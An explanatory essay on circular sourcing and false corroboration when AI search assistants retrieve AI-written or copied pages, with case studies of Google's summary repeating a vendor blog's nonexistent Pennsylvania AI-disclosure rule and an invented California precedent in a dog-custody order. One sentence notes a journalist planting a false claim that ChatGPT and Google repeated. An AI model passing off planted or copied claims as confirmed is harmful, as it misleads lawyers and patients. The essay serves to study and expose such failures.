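# Circular sourcing when AI advisors retrieve AI-written reference material in law, medicine and compliance

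## How one source can look like several

Circular sourcing occurs when the sources supporting a claim depend on one another or on the claim itself. If three texts make the same claim but all draw it from one document, their agreement confirms nothing, though a reader who finds all three will take the agreement as confirmation. This is called false corroboration, and the shared document is the root source.

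Circular sourcing is much older than AI, and intelligence officers and encyclopaedia editors have their own words for it. It has a new form because lawyers, doctors, patients and compliance staff (who make sure an organisation follows the rules that apply to it) now consult retrieval-augmented assistants. These AI systems search the web or a collection of documents and write an answer from the results, usually with citations. Language models also write a growing share of the pages, papers and reference entries that such searches return. Much of that material is accurate, but when it is wrong, one assistant can repeat the error, somebody can publish the answer, and a second assistant can cite the publication as evidence.

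### Circular reporting: uranium from Niger

Intelligence services use the term circular reporting for a single piece of information that reaches analysts by several routes and looks new each time. A well-known case began on 15 October 2001, when the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which gathers reports from agents and foreign services, circulated a foreign service's report that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. Reports widely identified the service as Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. Three days later the CIA told senior officials that no other source corroborated the reported agreement.

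A second report followed on 5 February 2002, with what purported to be the verbatim text of the contract, and a third on 25 March. All three came from the same foreign service, which never told the CIA who its own source was, and none of them named the service. Analysts at the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency found the second report more impressive than the first because it had more detail, although that detail came from the same service. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the story throughout, partly because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines.

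The story then spread through the government's own papers. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote up the contract a week after the second report, without judging its credibility. In July the Department of Energy listed the deal among three signs that Iraq might be reviving its nuclear program. In October the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American agencies, described Iraq as "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake". The three papers came from different bodies, but all relied on the same foreign service for their claims about Niger. In November a French official told American diplomats that France also believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium there. This looked like confirmation from a second country until March 2003, when Washington learned that the French had used the same documents.

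An Italian journalist gave those documents to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. A State Department analyst was immediately suspicious of an odd-looking stamp. CIA analysts did not ask for copies until January, because they thought they already had the text. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, examined the papers and found forged signatures, wrong titles for officials, an out-of-date law and a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were forgeries, and the CIA agreed four days later, as the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* recounts. The CIA concluded that its three original reports rested on the forgeries and recalled the reports in April.

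The CIA's reporting had contained the same wrong weekday all along. A mistake shared by two texts is good evidence that one derives from the other, and formal tests for copying build on that principle.

In September 2002 the British government said in a published paper on Iraqi weapons that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. President Bush attributed the claim to the British in his State of the Union address in January 2003. Officials preferred that attribution because the British paper was public and the American intelligence was secret, but the CIA's deputy director had told senators in October 2002 that the British had stretched the point. PBS (2004) reported that Lord Butler's official review later concluded that the British claim did not rest on the forged documents. If Butler was right, the story had more than one original source, though far fewer than the number of papers that repeated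 it.

Withdrawing a source also does little to remove its copies. In May 2002 American defence intelligence issued a notice that an Iraqi informant on mobile weapons laboratories was a fabricator, but did not recall his report. By July analysts were using the report again, and it went into the October estimate.

### Citogenesis: the Brazilian aardvark

Wikipedia made a tighter version of the same error possible, because anyone can edit an entry and the entry can then cite the people who copied it. This is called citogenesis, after a November 2011 xkcd comic by Randall Munroe whose title puns on cytogenesis, the formation of cells. *Citogenesis* shows the process in four steps. First, someone adds a made-up claim to Wikipedia, in this case that Steven Chu, a future US energy secretary, designed the "scroll lock" key in a college project. A rushed writer then copies the claim from Wikipedia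 into an article. When readers who doubt the claim flag the entry for review, an editor finds the article and adds it as the citation. Other writers now have a real source and repeat the claim.

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a seventeen-year-old in New York City, edited the Wikipedia entry on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up as a private joke and gave no source. In June 2010 several British newspapers used the name for a group of coatis living wild in Cumbria. It also appeared in books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge. The Wikipedia entry then gained a citation for the name, to a newspaper article that had repeated it. In 2014 the journalist Eric Randall exposed the joke, and the name was removed from the entry.

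The coati entry is truly circular because it came to rely on a source derived from it. The Niger claim was at most partly circular, since it spread from one forgery into many papers.

Nicknames are harmless, and one that enough people repeat arguably becomes real, but repetition can't make a wrong date correct. In 2009 somebody entered 1991 on Wikipedia as the release year of a Casio watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Primary sources confirmed 1989 more than once, yet the wrong year survived until 2019 because the BBC counted as a reliable secondary source and outweighed the primary ones. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* describes how a fictitious Scottish inventor of the electric toaster fooled newspapers, teachers and officials for more than a decade, until a fifteen-year-old schoolboy noticed a problem.

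### From a question to a citation

People did all the copying in these cases, at the pace of newspapers and committees. A retrieval-augmented assistant copies in seconds, through several steps, none of which ordinarily checks where a claim came from.

The system first turns the question into one or more search queries, often in different words. If the question contains a mistake, the queries usually do too. For example, if someone asks what a certain filing rule requires, the system searches for that rule whether or not it exists.

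A search engine ranks the documents in its index by estimated relevance. It scores them by the words they share with the query and by closeness of meaning, which it measures by comparing lists of numbers that a model has computed for the query and each document. Web search engines add other signals, such as links from other sites. A page that answers the question in nearly the question's own words scores well, and a page written by a language model to answer common questions is likely to do this.

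Next, the system cuts the top documents into passages, often a few hundred words each, and passes a handful to the language model. This leaves out qualifications that appear elsewhere in the document. For example, a formatting change in the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq put the State Department's opinion that the African uranium claims were "highly dubious" about 60 pages from the uranium passage. A program that retrieved only the uranium passage would have missed that opinion, as could a human reader in a hurry. Many systems also filter out duplicates at this stage. These filters catch pages with the same wording but miss paraphrases, and a language model can produce any number of paraphrases at almost no cost.

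The model then writes the answer using the question and the chosen passages. If three passages agree, the model can't tell from the text whether they have one origin or three. In some designs the model cites its sources as it writes, and in others a separate program adds citations afterwards by matching each sentence to a passage.

A citation shows, at best, that the cited page contains the claim. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above search results, stated as fact that microscopic bees power computers. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) opens with this case, in which the summary had cited an April Fool's joke. The link was correct, and a reader who clicked on it would have found the claim.

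A reader who clicks a citation can check whether the page exists and whether it contains the claim, but needs outside evidence to know whether the claim is true. To tell whether the page is independent of the others in the list, the reader needs its provenance, and web pages rarely include a record of where their content came from and which documents it passed through.

### The four links of the loop

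When AI does both the writing and the looking-up, the circle has four links:

1. Drafting: an AI writes a false statement.
2. Publication: a person or an automated site puts it where a search can find it.
3. Repetition: an assistant retrieves the page and repeats the statement in an answer.
4. Return: somebody publishes that answer, and an assistant retrieves it as evidence for the same statement.

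A case is a closed loop only if there is evidence for all four. If there is evidence for only the first three, an AI's error has misled an AI's readers but has not yet come back as support for itself.

Some links are much easier to establish than others. A dated page or an archived copy is enough to show publication, and in an encyclopaedia written by an AI, such as Grokipedia, drafting and publication are almost one step. Elsewhere, it is harder to show that an AI drafted the text. An author may admit to using a chatbot or leave a stray line of its output in the text, but AI-detection software gives only a probability. Even a page that an AI certainly wrote may contain an error that a human supplied, as a joke or by mistake.

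The best evidence that an assistant repeated a page's error is a saved answer that links to the page. Without the link, the model may have absorbed the error in training or produced a similar one by itself, although an odd detail common to both texts makes copying more likely. Return is the hardest to show because it requires the assistant's answer, the text published from it, and a later answer that relies on that text. Most conversations with assistants are private, and people who paste an answer into a memo or blog post seldom mention it, so the lack of a documented return is weak evidence that none happened.

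Circular sourcing is easy to confuse with an assistant inventing a claim unaided, which can happen without any false page. Shao attributes such inventions to the way language models generate the statistically likely next word, and says that access to a search engine reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. An unaided invention often changes when the user asks again or asks another company's assistant. An error on a retrievable page can come back the same every time, from several assistants, because they all fetch that page. Asking a second assistant is therefore a fair test for invention but a poor one for circular sourcing. If somebody publishes an invented claim, it can become the start of a loop.

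Model collapse differs from circular sourcing. Models trained on the output of earlier models degrade over successive generations, losing rare cases first and then variety in general. Shao describes this as a possible "AI-on-AI" feedback loop, fed by a scarcity of fresh human writing. Model collapse changes the model itself and requires a new round of training, whereas circular sourcing leaves the model unchanged and can happen between one question and the next, through a single page. If a publisher corrects the page, that fixes the retrieved error once the search index updates, but a model trained on the old version keeps whatever it learned.

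### The arithmetic of false corroboration

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the error from counting copies as separate sources. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 80% of sources of a given kind would contain the claim if it were true, and 20% if it were false. Each independent source that contains the claim then multiplies the odds by four, because 80% is four times 20%.

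One source brings the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. A second brings them to 16 to 9, or about 64%, and a third to 64 to 9, or about 88%.

Suppose the second and third pages are copies of the first. A copy is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, because the copier only reproduces what is on the first page. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays at 31%, where the first page put it. A reader who takes the three pages for independent sources would estimate the probability at 88%, although the claim is still more likely false than true.

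Real pages often fall between pure copying and independent research. Suppose each later page copies the first page half the time and does its own research the other half. A later page will then contain the claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%, if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, if it is false. Each later page that contains the claim therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, and three pages give odds of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 to 9, which is even.

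| Pages that contain the claim | All independent | Later pages copy half the time | All copies of one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 94% | 31% |

The bottom row is the most worrying where publishing is cheap. Ten mutually independent sources would make the claim practically certain, but ten copies of one source support it no more than the first copy does. Some newsrooms require two independent sources before they print a fact. In this example, the second source adds 33 percentage points to the claim's probability, but only if it is independent of the first.

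Pages may not be independent even if none was copied from another. Two websites that use the same language model to answer the same question may publish the same wrong answer, and a search for shared wording or links between them could easily find nothing.

The factor of four is also an assumption, and it is too high for some pages. If a model writes confidently about a subject on which it has no evidence, its page is about as likely to contain the claim when the claim is false as when it is true. The ratio is then close to one even for the first page, and the probability stays near 10%.

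### Why specialist questions are exposed

On a popular subject, a false page competes with thousands of others, many written by people who know the subject well. There may be only three pages on a county court's filing requirements, a rare side effect or a reporting duty in one industry. A data void is a question on which so little has been written that a few pages determine the search results. Shao uses the term for gaps in a model's training data, and the two kinds of gap tend to coincide because obscure subjects get little coverage both online and in training data. Shao also notes that models do better where there is plenty of good material and firm expert agreement. One study Shao cites found that ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with broad consensus. Legal, medical and compliance questions often lack these conditions, especially when they concern one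 jurisdiction or one uncommon condition.

The lack of reliable search results is worst when the thing searched for was invented. A search for a nonexistent rule by its invented name returns only pages that repeat the invention. Nobody has written a page denying the rule, because there was nothing to deny until it appeared. The phrase "Brazilian aardvark" benefited from this for six years, because the people who used it in print were mostly those who had believed it.

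Some of the signs professional readers use to judge a source can mislead them here. A case name with a volume and page number, a rule with a subsection, or a paper with authors, journal and year used to be a sign that somebody had consulted the record, because a convincing fake was hard to make. A language model produces these formats as easily as any other text, and it can write a correctly formatted reference to a work or decision that does not exist. Shao suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone make such errors persuasive, but adds that this still needs testing.

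Claims in law, medicine and compliance are harder to check than everyday facts because the original source may be in a paid database, a subscription journal or a clerk's office with limited hours. It is also harder to confirm that a rule doesn't exist than that it does. A lawyer has to find a rule only once to know it exists, but may have to read the whole rulebook, its amendments and the local practice directions to be sure it doesn't. People often ask an assistant because they want to avoid that reading.

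## A Pennsylvania court rule that never existed

In May 2026, Google's generated summary for the search "Pennsylvania AI disclosure lawyers" listed "mandatory disclosure of Generative AI (GAI) in court filings" among the state's key developments. Adding "August 2024" to the search produced the claim that, as of that month, "Pennsylvania mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions". Pennsylvania has no such rule. Above the Law's *Google's AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* reported both answers. It also reported that Brian Alenduff, a consultant who maintains a tracker of rules on AI in legal practice, had looked for the origin of the claim and believed it was a software company's blog post.

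Everything known about the search results comes from that one article. Other copies, such as Xira's *Google's AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* (2026), are reposts and don't independently confirm its account. The law is easier to check because the courts and bar associations publish their documents.

### What Pennsylvania requires

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court sets the procedural rules for the state's courts, and federal courts in the state follow separate rules. Bar associations are professional bodies and can't impose filing requirements. A duty to disclose AI use "in all court submissions" would therefore need a state supreme court rule and matching rules in the federal courts.

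The document closest to the claim is Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200, *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Pennsylvania Bar Association and Philadelphia Bar Association published in May 2024. Their ethics committees wrote that lawyers "must ensure the accuracy and relevance of the citations they use", but only that they "should be transparent with clients, colleagues, and the courts" about AI tools. The opinion ends with a caveat that it is "advisory only" and does not bind the state's disciplinary board or any court.

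Some individual judges do require disclosure. The committees quoted a standing order (a judge's general instructions for cases before that judge) from the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. It requires filers to state whether they used generative AI and to certify that they have verified every citation. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke names two federal judges in the state who have addressed the matter. Michael Baylson requires parties to disclose their use of generative AI, and Kelley Hodge allows them to use it if they comply with ethical rules and disclosure requirements. In one case in November 2025, Judge Gail Weilheimer of the Eastern District suspected a lawyer of relying heavily on generative AI and warned that the lawyer's future filings must contain accurate citations to avoid sanctions, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

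Two counties have gone further than the state. Butler County's trial court has required anyone filing there to attach an affidavit about generative AI since 21 October 2024, according to JD Supra's *Butler County, Pennsylvania Court Filings to Require Generative AI Affidavit* (2024). Westmoreland County put a similar requirement on its website in March 2026. However, Evans Legal's *Westmoreland Co. Order for Generative AI* (2026) found no record of the order in the Pennsylvania Bulletin, the state's official gazette, so it may not be in force.

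The state supreme court has adopted one AI policy, and it covers only judges and court staff. According to the Unified Judicial System of Pennsylvania's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the court set up an advisory committee in 2024, adopted the committee's interim policy on 9 September 2025 and put it into effect on 8 December. Above the Law also cites a 50-state survey by the American Bar Association that classes Pennsylvania as "court dependent", meaning that the rules vary from one courtroom to the next.

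Neither the county requirements nor the court policy took effect in August 2024. The false rule was still plausible, because a lawyer may well have heard of a colleague who had to file an AI affidavit in Butler County.

### The bullet point and its copies

Google listed Paxton's *2025 State Bar Guidance on Legal AI* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells an AI legal assistant, as one of the sources for its summary. According to the post's list of state requirements, Pennsylvania "Mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions". The Pennsylvania bullet also describes transparency as a filing requirement and gives August 2024 as the implementation date, but it names no rule, court or order and has no links. The post also advises law firms to check all legal citations and summaries against primary sources.

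Google's sentence and the bullet share ten consecutive words, from "mandates" to "submissions", as well as the date and the phrase "filing requirement". That much overlap can't plausibly be coincidence, and Google listed the post as a source. This is good evidence that its summary repeated the error from a web page rather than inventing it. The search terms probably helped too, because a query containing "August 2024" favours a page with that date on it. The summary therefore confirmed a date that the searcher had supplied.

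Alenduff also found a post on Twinladder.ai, apparently a comparison of state bar guidance, that repeats Paxton's language. Above the Law left open whether Twinladder took the wording from Google's summary or whether its post led Google to treat the mistake as independently confirmed, and said that the order doesn't really matter. The order makes no difference to a lawyer misled by the summary, but it does determine whether this was a closed loop and which page somebody would have to correct first.

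| Possible order | What it would mean | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Paxton, then Twinladder, then Google | One root source and one copy, both available to Google | A copy of Twinladder's post older than any saved summary with the phrase |
| Paxton, then Google, then Twinladder | Google's output became a web page, and the loop closed if Google later drew on that page | A saved summary with the phrase, older than Twinladder's post |
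| An unknown text, then Paxton and Twinladder separately | Paxton's post is not the root source | An older page or newsletter with the same wording |
| An assistant's answer, then Paxton | The error began with AI | Paxton's drafts or chat records |

Twinladder's post could also be older than Paxton's, although Alenduff's conclusion suggests otherwise. The article gives no publication date for either post and doesn't describe how Alenduff ruled out earlier sources.

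The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated snapshots of web pages, could settle part of this. A snapshot can show that a page existed by a certain day, but not when it was first published. It would have to contain the bullet itself, since a company can add a line to an old post. Google generates its summaries in response to searches and keeps no public archive of them, so proving the second order in the table would depend on screenshots people happened to take, which are less likely to exist than archived pages.

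### Why two pages looked like confirmation

A lawyer who doubted the summary and searched further could have found both posts, on two different companies' sites, giving the same requirement and the same date. That agreement would have been reassuring, but two people would be expected to give the same date whether they had each read a real rule or copied the same bullet. The wording separates the two cases. Independent summaries of a regulation usually share its name but differ in phrasing, whereas these posts shared the phrasing.

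If one post copied the other, the second was not further evidence that the rule existed. It is unknown whether Google's system made the same mistake as the imagined lawyer. The article contains no evidence that Twinladder's post changed the summary, and a single page that closely matched the query could have been enough to produce it.

Real statewide rules, by comparison, are easy to look up. On 28 May 2026 Florida's supreme court amended Rule 2.515 of its rules of general practice, and anyone who signs a court filing there must now certify that the legal authorities in it exist and are accurately cited, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). New York's rule, Part 161, took effect on 1 June, and LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026) quotes its text. Neither state requires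 lawyers to disclose AI use, and Florida's court overrode the local orders that did. The court's main stated reason was to replace varied local rules with a uniform one, the NY Daily Record (2026) reported.

### Whether AI wrote the first post

No source shows that an AI wrote Paxton's post. The company sells an AI product, the post names no author and its prose is formulaic, but all of this is also true of much marketing copy written by people. A person in a hurry or a language model could have mistaken the bar associations' advice about transparency, or news of the Butler County affidavit, for a state mandate.

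Lists like this one sometimes come from AI. In February 2025 the legal technology site LawSites published a compendium of ethics opinions on generative AI and credited generative AI with compiling it. A copy of the table posted on Xira dates the Pennsylvania opinion to June 2024, a month too late. The error is minor and has no known connection to Paxton's bullet.

The evidence establishes two of the four links in the loop, publication and repetition. Whether an AI drafted the original error is unknown. Return may have happened through Twinladder, but this is unproven. Even if the original error was human, this is still a modern kind of circular sourcing, in which an automated system presents a vendor's unsourced sentence as state law.

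### Changes since May 2026

Pennsylvania still has no statewide AI rule for people who file in court. *Pa. Supreme Court Justices Talk AI, Looming Financial Troubles* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that a committee of state legislators asked two of the justices in March 2026 how the court might approach ethics rules for lawyers using AI. *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (Couloumbis, 2026) reported in November that a committee advising the court was considering a verification rule to keep "inaccurate, misleading, or fabricated information" out of filings. Verification is a different duty from disclosure, and a rule still under consideration in November 2026 can't be evidence of a mandate dated August 2024.

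That news could itself mislead a careless searcher. The Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026) both carry the story Couloumbis wrote for the newsroom Spotlight PA, so three news sites offer one piece of reporting. The Post-Gazette's copy opens with a note that the story first appeared in a Spotlight PA newsletter, while neither blog post has a comparable note about its origin. An assistant that dropped the "may" from either newspaper's headline would come close to repeating the old error, and could cite a newspaper for it.

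There appears to be no later report on whether Google has corrected its summary or whether Paxton and Twinladder have changed their posts. A new search would give only limited evidence of whether Google has made a correction, because its summaries vary with the wording of the query and can change from day to day.

### Harm without a false citation

Courts punish lawyers for citing cases that don't exist, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for them. The invented disclosure rule could cause harm even if no filing contained a false statement. Above the Law names no lawyer who acted on the rule, so the likely effects described below are inferred.

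A firm that believed the summary would add a disclosure to everything it filed in Pennsylvania. The disclosures would take time and tell the judge and the other side something they had no right to demand. They might also complicate the firm's malpractice coverage by putting its AI use on the public record. The Pennsylvania Bar Association and Philadelphia Bar Association noted in 2024 that some malpractice insurers would not cover AI use and that many policies limited its use in preparing documents, especially court filings.

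Misplaced trust is probably the more serious problem. A compliance officer who has ticked off "disclose AI use" for Pennsylvania may stop looking and miss the rules that do apply. Butler County requires its own affidavit. The standing order that the bar committees quoted requires filers to certify that they have verified every citation, which disclosure alone doesn't satisfy. Lawyers in the state have mostly got into trouble over unchecked content. *Pennsylvania*, a Legal AI Governance page last verified in April 2026, reports that Spotlight PA documented at least 13 cases of AI fabrication in the state's courts in 2025, and that in December that year the Commonwealth Court, one of the state's appeals courts, struck out a brief over unverified AI-generated content.

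Caution makes the error hard to correct. The law firm Duane Morris advised litigators to err on the side of caution when in doubt about disclosure requirements. That is sensible for a single filing, since an unnecessary disclosure does far less harm than a sanction. But lawyers who half believe in the rule will then behave as if it were real, and because nobody objects to an unnecessary disclosure, they never find out that it isn't. Florida's new certificate wouldn't catch the mistake either, because the signer vouches only for the authorities cited in the document, and a needless disclosure need not cite any.

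There appears to be no other recorded case of a false regulation whose chain of sources can be traced this clearly. The nearest parallel is a deliberate test by the journalist Thomas Germain, who planted a false claim that he was a hot-dog-eating champion, which ChatGPT and Google then repeated. The lack of other cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare, since a mistake that leads only to extra paperwork seldom reaches a court or a newspaper. Alenduff could recognise this one because he already kept a list of the real rules. Paxton's post has two similar bullets, on cloud tools in California and compulsory AI training in New York, and neither names a rule that a reader could look up.

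## An invented precedent in a California custody case

After a hearing in September 2024, a family court commissioner in San Diego refused a man shared custody of a dog and signed an order that cited two precedents. Neither exists as cited. One of them, "Marriage of Twigg (1984) 34 Cal.3d 926", had appeared in an article on Reddit. Almost everything known about Google's invented Pennsylvania rule comes from one article, but letters and court papers document the history of the Twigg citation. In March 2026 the California Court of Appeal recounted most of that history in *In re Domestic Partnership of Campos and Munoz*. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, a packet of seminar materials, reprints the opinion in full.

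The citation refers to page 926 of volume 34 of the California Reports, third series, which belongs to *People v. Mozingo*, a 1983 criminal case. Anybody who looked it up would have seen the problem immediately, but a program that checked only whether the page existed would have accepted the citation. The other precedent, "Marriage of Teegarden (1995) 33 Cal.App.4th 1572", used the name of a real 1986 decision about spousal support for a husband with lupus.

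### From Reddit to a signed order

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022, and the judgment did not mention pets. Two years later Torres asked the court for shared custody of Kyra, a Labrador who lived with Munoz. California law lets judges decide who keeps a household pet, but few appeal decisions explain how. Figueroa, in *How a dog visitation dispute in San Diego turned into a warning*, reported that Torres's later lawyer, David Beavans, took the appeal because he hoped to set a precedent on this question. The lack of decisions was a data void, so a page describing a landmark decision on the subject had almost no competition.

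Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free. By Munoz's account, a paralegal friend sent her the Reddit article, whose author wrote about pet custody battles under the name Sassafras Patterdale. The article called Twigg a "watershed" California Supreme Court case that required courts to consider the parties' emotional well-being and stability. Bonar said somebody read the article aloud at a family dinner and that she believed it. She cited Twigg and Teegarden in a letter to Torres's lawyer, and Munoz cited Twigg in a declaration to the court. In reply, Torres's side disputed Munoz's facts but did not question the precedent.

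The commissioner ruled for Munoz and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. This is common practice in some trial courts, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* explains. Torres's lawyer put both invented precedents into the draft, and the commissioner signed it.

| Document | Where its author got the precedent | Who could have checked |
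|---|---|---|
| Reddit article | Unknown | The blogger |
| Bonar's letter | Twigg from the Reddit article, by her account; Teegarden unexplained | Bonar, then Torres's lawyer |
| Munoz's declaration | The Reddit article | Bonar, whose name was on the form, then Torres's lawyer |
| Proposed order | The hearing, the letter or the declaration | Torres's lawyer |
| Signed order | The proposed order | The commissioner and court staff |
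| Bonar's first appeal paper | The declaration and the signed order, by her account | Bonar |
| Bonar's second appeal paper | The same, with new details from a source she could not remember | Bonar, after the other side had warned her |

The fourth row is uncertain because nobody gave the Court of Appeal a transcript of the hearing. Figueroa reported that the commissioner had noted both cases when ruling, and that the losing lawyer wrote down what the commissioner had said. That would explain how Teegarden got into the order. The only earlier mention the opinion records is in Bonar's letter, which was not a court document. Alternatively, the lawyer may have taken the case straight from the letter.

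The claim grew stronger as it passed from one document to the next. In the Reddit article, Twigg was about custody in general. Munoz then argued in a declaration that the precedent "applies to pet custody". In the order, a court "has to take" the parties' well-being into account "when deciding pet visitation and custody", as if an earlier court had said so. Bonar then used both cases on appeal to argue that Torres's question was not new, though it was still open and no court had considered it.

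### Two false confirmations

In August 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed Torres's appeal because he had not filed an opening brief. When he tried to revive it, Bonar cited the two cases in opposition. She later explained that she had "mistakenly assumed" that the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the trial court's record. She also told the court that Twigg had "entered the record from two sources", her client's declaration and the commissioner's order.

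Those sources were not independent. Only Munoz's side had put Twigg forward, and nobody had looked the case up before the order recorded the ruling, so the order added no evidence that Twigg existed. Bonar's own letter had cited both cases before the commissioner signed anything, so she was treating her side's claim as the court's confirmation of it. The Wikipedia entry on the coati had come to rely on a newspaper in the same way.

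The other false confirmation came after Torres's side finally said that the cases were invented. Bonar replied that Twigg was "a legitimate California Supreme Court case" and added "195 Cal.Rptr. 718, 670 P.2d 340, decided on July 5, 1984". Publishers print the same California decision in several series of law reports, and lawyers list the extra locations as parallel citations. Bonar's citations made it look as if three publishers had printed Twigg, but neither new citation led to a case of that name, and no California case called Twigg was decided on that day. The date also contradicted the original citation, because the decision at the page first cited dates from 1983.

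Bonar accused her opponent of "inadequate database searches". The court granted Torres's motion and ordered Bonar to produce a copy of Twigg from an official reporter. She then admitted that the case did not exist.

In *Citation Laundering*, James Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at another district of the Court of Appeal, describes how an invented case gains credibility each time it enters a more official document, because each reader assumes that an earlier one checked it. He contrasts this with property law, which sometimes protects an honest buyer who relied on the public record. Legal citation has no such protection, so a lawyer who copies a false case from a judge's order is still responsible for it. Mixon's title describes the route from Reddit to the signed order well. The appeal papers went further, since Bonar relied on an order that contained her own side's claim.

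### Whether AI invented Twigg

At oral argument Bonar said that she could not remember where the parallel citations and the date had come from. She had no paid subscription to a legal research service at the time and was using other online resources, including AI. She conceded that she may have got fictitious information about both cases from AI tools. The court made no further finding about the source of the added details. Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers* calls an AI origin almost certain. That is a reasonable guess, because a chatbot asked for the full citation of a nonexistent case may well supply plausible volume numbers, while a person would have little reason to make up numbers that an opponent was about to check.

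Nobody has established where the Reddit citation came from. The court described Teegarden as "apparently generated by AI", but Twigg only as a nonexistent case discussed in an article by a blogger who was not a lawyer. Press accounts were less careful. Hiltzik, in *How a custody fight over an old dog*, called both citations AI-fabricated, although he also traced Twigg to the blogger, and Techdirt described a hallucination that began on Reddit. The blogger may have used a chatbot, copied another page or made the case up. The blogger's drafts or an earlier page with the same citation could show which. The opinion does not date the article, so the claim that it came before Bonar's letter rests on what Munoz and Bonar told the court.

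The evidence firmly establishes only one of the four links in the loop, publication. People did all the copying up to the signed order, and no saved answer shows an assistant retrieving the Reddit article. If a chatbot did supply the parallel citations, it may have invented them from the wording of the question without finding any page.

### An error that left the order standing

The Court of Appeal agreed with Torres that the family court had abused its discretion, the test for overturning this kind of decision, by relying on fictional cases. It still affirmed the order because Torres had forfeited the right to raise the error on appeal. His own lawyer had drafted the order containing the false citations and had not objected. The court also declined to set out a test for pet custody because, without a transcript, it couldn't tell what the commissioner had considered.

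The court fined Bonar $5,000. Lawyers in two earlier California cases had paid $1,500 and $1,750 for citing fabricated authority, but Bonar had added fictitious details after the warning and had still not fully explained them. The court sent its opinion to the State Bar, which disciplines lawyers, and ordered her to report the sanction herself. She told Hiltzik she was not challenging the sanction and advised other lawyers to "verify all third-party sources".

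One good reason for the forfeiture is that courts want objections while a mistake is still easy to fix. Another is that a lawyer could otherwise keep quiet about a false case and use it later to overturn a loss. The court cited an earlier ruling that forfeiture exists partly to deter such gamesmanship. There is no sign that Torres's lawyer kept quiet on purpose, but she had a duty to check every citation in a paper she submitted, and looking up one page would have been enough to catch the false one. The order also rested on the commissioner's finding that Torres had no substantial relationship with the dog because he had not visited in the past year.

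On the other hand, a lawyer told to write up a ruling is supposed to record what the judge decided. If Figueroa's account of the hearing is right, leaving out the two cases would have misstated the commissioner's reasons. The lawyer could have recorded the cases and objected to them, but the commissioner relied on them, and the Court of Appeal said that checking was "imperative for both the court and the parties". The result was also odd for the clients, because Torres lost even though his side had exposed the fake cases that Munoz's side had used to win.

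In 2025, Georgia's appeals court had reversed a similar order in *Shahid v. Esaam* because the fake cases made it defective on its face and prevented proper review. The California judges cited that decision with approval and noted that they had discretion to overlook the forfeiture, but declined because this would excuse Torres's lawyer. Forfeiture is a fair way to decide which party should bear the consequences, but it leaves a signed order on the court's record that rests on law that doesn't exist. The judges might have kept the result and struck out the false cases without harming Munoz.

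### When somebody did object

In its forfeiture ruling, the court wrote that it was "confident the error would have been avoided" if Torres had objected in time. The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), decided by a different panel on 28 May, is a reason to doubt that an objection would have worked.

A mother in Fresno County sought a restraining order to protect her son from his father. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that relied on "Enrique M. v. Angelina V. (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788", a case that does not exist. The brief also misstated the statutory definition of abuse, treating a fear of imminent serious injury as a requirement when it is only one of four alternatives. The mother's lawyer promptly pointed out both mistakes, but the judge repeated them in ruling for the father.

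The appeal judges could tell that the passage came from the brief. It matched the brief almost word for word, with "Bethany", the mother's name, changed to "Mother". Both texts also left out the same space after a section symbol. The missing space was a clue to the source, like the wrong weekday in the Niger papers.

The panel applied the rule from *Campos* that relying on fictional cases is an abuse of discretion. This time it reversed and sent the case to a new judge. The trial court had also ignored a proper request for a written explanation of its decision. The panel didn't say whether AI had produced the false case.

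Together, the rulings favor the party who objects, as forfeiture is meant to. They also show the limit of Mixon's remedy. The mother's lawyer checked and told the judge, yet the invented case still went into the ruling, although Mixon argues that citation laundering fails as soon as anyone in the chain checks. The case was removed only on appeal, some 17 months after the December 2024 ruling that denied the child protection.

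### What a search finds afterwards

A trial court's order isn't precedent for other cases, so the signed order in the dog case was unlikely to mislead many lawyers. But the Court of Appeal published its opinion, and legal databases carry published opinions. The invented citation to Twigg therefore now appears many times in a genuine source, though that source explains that the citation is false.

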